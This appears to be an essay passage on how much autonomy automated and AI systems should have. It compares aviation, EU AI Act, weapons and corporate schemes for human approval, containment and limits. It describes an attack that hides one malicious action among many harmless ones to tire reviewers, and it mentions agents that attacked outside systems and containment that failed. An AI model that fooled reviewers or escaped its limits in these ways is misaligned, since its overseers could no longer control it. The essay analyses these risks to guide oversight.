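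Aviation authorities class failures in an airliner's systems by their effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. A "major" failure should happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one less than once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one less than once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. These limits are averages per flight hour, so scattered failures and simultaneous ones can produce the same figure.

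Regulators can ground a whole type of aircraft once they discover a shared fault, as they did in 2019 after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The planes shared flawed software, but it became dangerous only when a plane's sensor gave false readings. The crashes were more than four months apart, so grounding the fleet after the second could still prevent a third, but grounding would come too late for a fault that struck every plane in the same minute.

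The European Union's AI Act addresses reach more directly. It lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, including as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This category sets no minimum number of customers, so it treats a town's waterworks much like a national grid. But when the European Commission considers adding uses to the list, it must weigh how many people the harm could affect, whether the harm is reversible, and how autonomously the system acts.

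The Act separately covers "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which it defines partly by their reach in the European market. A model counts as having a high impact on that market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. The Act also presumes that a model is highly capable if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that measures computing power rather than reach. Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents, but they don't have to have a person review each decision.

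The Act comes closest to requiring human approval of each decision in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a list of suspects. In general, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A false match can be terrible for the person identified but usually affects no one else, so this requirement reflects the severity of the harm more than its reach.

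Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made reach central to his analysis of autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines damage potential as the harm a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the weapon is, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

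Suppose a faulty weapon carries 40 missiles and fires ten a minute. If a person must approve each shot and notices the fault after the first, the weapon fires one missile at the wrong target. If a person only supervises and needs a minute to react, it fires ten. If nobody can intervene, it fires all 40. Scharre argues that a military should also add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in operation, because they probably share the flaw. With 100 such weapons and no way to intervene, the total is 4,000 missiles.

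He values human approval mainly because it limits repeated errors. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft even though people were involved in both decisions. The operators hadn't prevented these errors, but they could stop the system before it made more. He compares the operators to the circuit breakers that halt trading when a stock market falls. This is a strong argument for human approval because it holds even if the reviewer misses the first mistake.

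Companies have begun to write similar rules for AI agents. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) describes a scheme for the oil company ExxonMobil that rates what a system can do separately from what it may do. The capability rating, from C1 to C5, sets the upper limit on the "allowed autonomy level", from A1 to A5. Reviewers then lower the allowed level, if necessary, until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a person starts every task, the company shouldn't deploy the system without redesigning it.

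| Allowed level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out a single task when called | Start each task |
| A2 | Give advice | Decide and act |
| A3 | Act, if a person approves or if the company can reverse or mitigate the effects | Supervise |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, including through irreversible actions | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
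| A5 | Make decisions within a policy | Set the policy |

One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could operate at A4, but the company holds it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. A second ExxonMobil system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could operate at A3, but may only give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong decision about equipment once the equipment is installed in a well.

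The scheme accounts for reversibility and potential impact, but relies on the company's own questionnaire to decide what is acceptable. It also assesses each application separately, so ten applications could each receive a cautious rating and still fail together if they used the same faulty model.

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose a numerical rule for agents that run computer networks. A proposed change gets a risk score:

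Risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

The Greek letters are weights that the operator chooses. Novelty measures how much the change differs from changes known to be safe, and test coverage measures how well the tests exercise what the change alters. The agent may make the change on its own only if the change passes the policy and safety checks and its score doesn't exceed the limit for the agent's level of autonomy.

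Because the score adds its three parts together, it can allow a change to the whole network and block a much smaller one. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1, blast radius has a weight of 0.5, the other two parts have weights of 0.2 and 0.3, and the limit is 0.5. A familiar, fully tested change to the entire network scores exactly 0.5 and could go ahead, while a new, untested change to 1% of the network scores 0.505 and could not. CrowdStrike's faulty file resembled the first change, because similar files had worked before, the automatic check had approved it, and it went to every customer at once. A separate limit on blast radius would stop a change that reaches too far, even if its total score were low enough. Bilal and colleagues present their formulas as a template that operators still need to calibrate, and they found much stronger evidence for agents that read and diagnose than for agents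 that make changes.

| Scheme | What it counts | What it assesses | What a worse rating changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure, controllability | One vehicle | Rigour of design and testing |
| Aircraft failure classes | Effects on the aircraft and people aboard | One aircraft | Maximum failure rate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Type of use | One AI system | Oversight, testing and documentation |
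| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Capability and reach | One model and all its users | Evaluation, security and incident reports |
| Scharre | Danger, speed, ammunition, range and time to correct | One weapon, then all of its type | Whether a person should approve each attack |
| Zheng and colleagues | Impact, reversibility, accountability | One application | What the agent may do alone |
| Bilal and colleagues | Blast radius, novelty, test coverage | One change | Whether the agent may make it alone |

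### Objections to limiting autonomy by reach

The most obvious objection is that many failures happen faster than people can respond. Knight Capital's software made about 1,500 trades a second, and the final collapse of Spain's grid left operators 22 seconds to respond. Scharre calls a steering wheel in a self-driving car at highway speed an "illusion of control" if the driver isn't paying attention. In an example from Huang and Zhou, an agent for a telephone network handles low-priority alerts alone and passes serious ones to a person, with a limit of five minutes for each alert. This follows the principle that people should make the most consequential decisions, but a delay is also likely to do the most harm when an alert is serious.

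Supporters of approval can reply that people can approve actions in advance. Engineers approve a plan for cutting off electricity customers months before a relay carries it out, and ExxonMobil's A4 and A5 work in a similar way. A company can also slow the system down to give people time, if the task allows it. But advance approval is weaker in situations the planners didn't foresee. Spain's defence plan, for example, did what its designers had approved and made the problem worse.

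Approval also creates a bottleneck. Waymo's remote staff could handle the usual number of requests but not the surge during the San Francisco blackout. An attacker can cause such a surge too. In a simulation by Turan, the attacker hides one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of harmless actions for review, the tired reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the reviewer stays alert and always catches it. The attack begins to succeed again when the attacker uses more than about 100 harmless actions.

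Reserving approval for a few important decisions would help with fatigue and surges. Claude Code's auto mode does something like this, returning to manual approvals after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Experienced users seem to make a similar adjustment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that these users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

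Someone still has to decide which actions are important. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Human experts might agree with each other more, but a company can't assume there is one correct list.

Withholding autonomy can also lead to deaths. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, keeping them off the road means more people are injured. Suppose a fleet prevents 20 injuries a year, but once every ten years all its cars stop at once and delay ambulances, which harms ten people. The mass stops harm one person a year on average, so banning the fleet because of its wide reach would mean 19 more injuries a year. Regulators may still be tempted to ban it, because the public would notice a street full of stalled cars but couldn't identify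 the people the fleet had kept from injury.

The best reply is that a company can limit what its cars share without reducing how much they drive. If it divides 1,000 cars into ten groups with separate servers and updates each group on a different day, a server failure or faulty update should stop only 100 of them. The cars still prevent as many crashes as before. Where such a division isn't possible, the objection is much stronger, and a regulator has to compare the two harms directly.

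A more fundamental objection is that nobody can know a system's reach in advance. A list of permissions would have missed the shareholders hurt in the Flash Crash, the customers of the car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS, and everyone outside OpenAI whose systems its agents attacked. Estimates of probability can be just as unreliable. Scharre recalls that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He also warns that small probabilities can mislead, since a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces at each encounter could do so hundreds of times in a campaign with millions of encounters.

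A regulator can respond by limiting a system's reach instead of trying to predict it. It doesn't need to know everything an agent might do with a bank account if the bank will pay out no more than $1,000 a day. Where nobody can set or test such a limit, the regulator could assume that the reach is large until the operator proves otherwise. This would restrict harmless systems that are hard to analyse, but would give operators a reason to build systems with clear limits.

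Many small permissions can also add up to a large one. The inequality applies to one decision at a time, so a company might let an agent spend up to $100 without approval. If the agent makes 1,000 purchases a day, it can waste $100,000 daily, and 50 agents can waste $5 million. Users also tend to accumulate permissions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these were broad enough to allow practically anything.

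Limits on totals deal with much of this. Bilal and colleagues give each agent limits on its tool use, time and risk, and the agent must stop when it reaches any of them. A company could set similar limits for all its agents together. Limits across companies would be harder to set, since no firm knows what its competitors' agents are about to do. In finance, that is a reason for price bands and trading halts that apply to the whole market.

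### Containment and proof instead of approval

Under the main rival rule, a system's reach would determine how tightly its operator must contain it and how much proof of safety the operator must supply. Human approval would depend on speed, and a person could approve a decision only if it could wait until they understood it. Otherwise, the operator would have to rely on containment and proof.

Containment can replace approval in the original inequality because it limits L. If an enforced limit keeps the loss from any error below $5,000, which is under the $7,100 threshold, a $5 review costs more than it saves on average, even with a reviewer who catches 70% of errors. As long as the limit holds, the operator doesn't need to know the average loss or worry about rare disasters. Unlike a human reviewer, a limit isn't subject to fatigue, and it can act as fast as the system it restrains.

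But limits need maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone must configure the sandbox for each new capability. People under pressure to finish a task may widen the sandbox too far or switch it off. Limits can also fail against a capable system, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and those that have held so far may not have been seriously tested.

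People are most valuable when they notice something the designers didn't anticipate. Scharre describes an American aircrew steering a bomb towards a suspected radar station in Serbia in 1999. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the bomb's camera became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the crew diverted the bomb to an empty field. A limit on the size of the explosion or the distance flown would not have saved the church. Nine seconds were enough because the crew were already watching that one bomb. Someone approving 50 unrelated requests an hour would probably have needed longer just to understand the situation.

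The two rules often lead to the same decision. A company sending new software to a million cars can usually wait a few hours for someone to examine the test results. If a faulty update would cost $100 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going out, even a reviewer who catches 5% of faults prevents an average loss of $5,000, which is probably more than the review costs. Both rules would require approval here. A relay that must act within a tenth of a second can't wait for approval, so the only choice is between a well-tested automatic relay and none.

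They differ mainly over frequent decisions that could wait for a person but already have a limit on the damage. Suppose the $5,000 limit fails in 1 of every 1,000 errors, and each failure leads to a $10 million loss. The average cost of an error then rises to about $15,000. A $5 review is worth its cost if the reviewer catches 70% of errors, but not if the reviewer catches 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught them. An operator can measure how well the limit and the reviewer work by introducing harmless test errors and counting how many each one stops.
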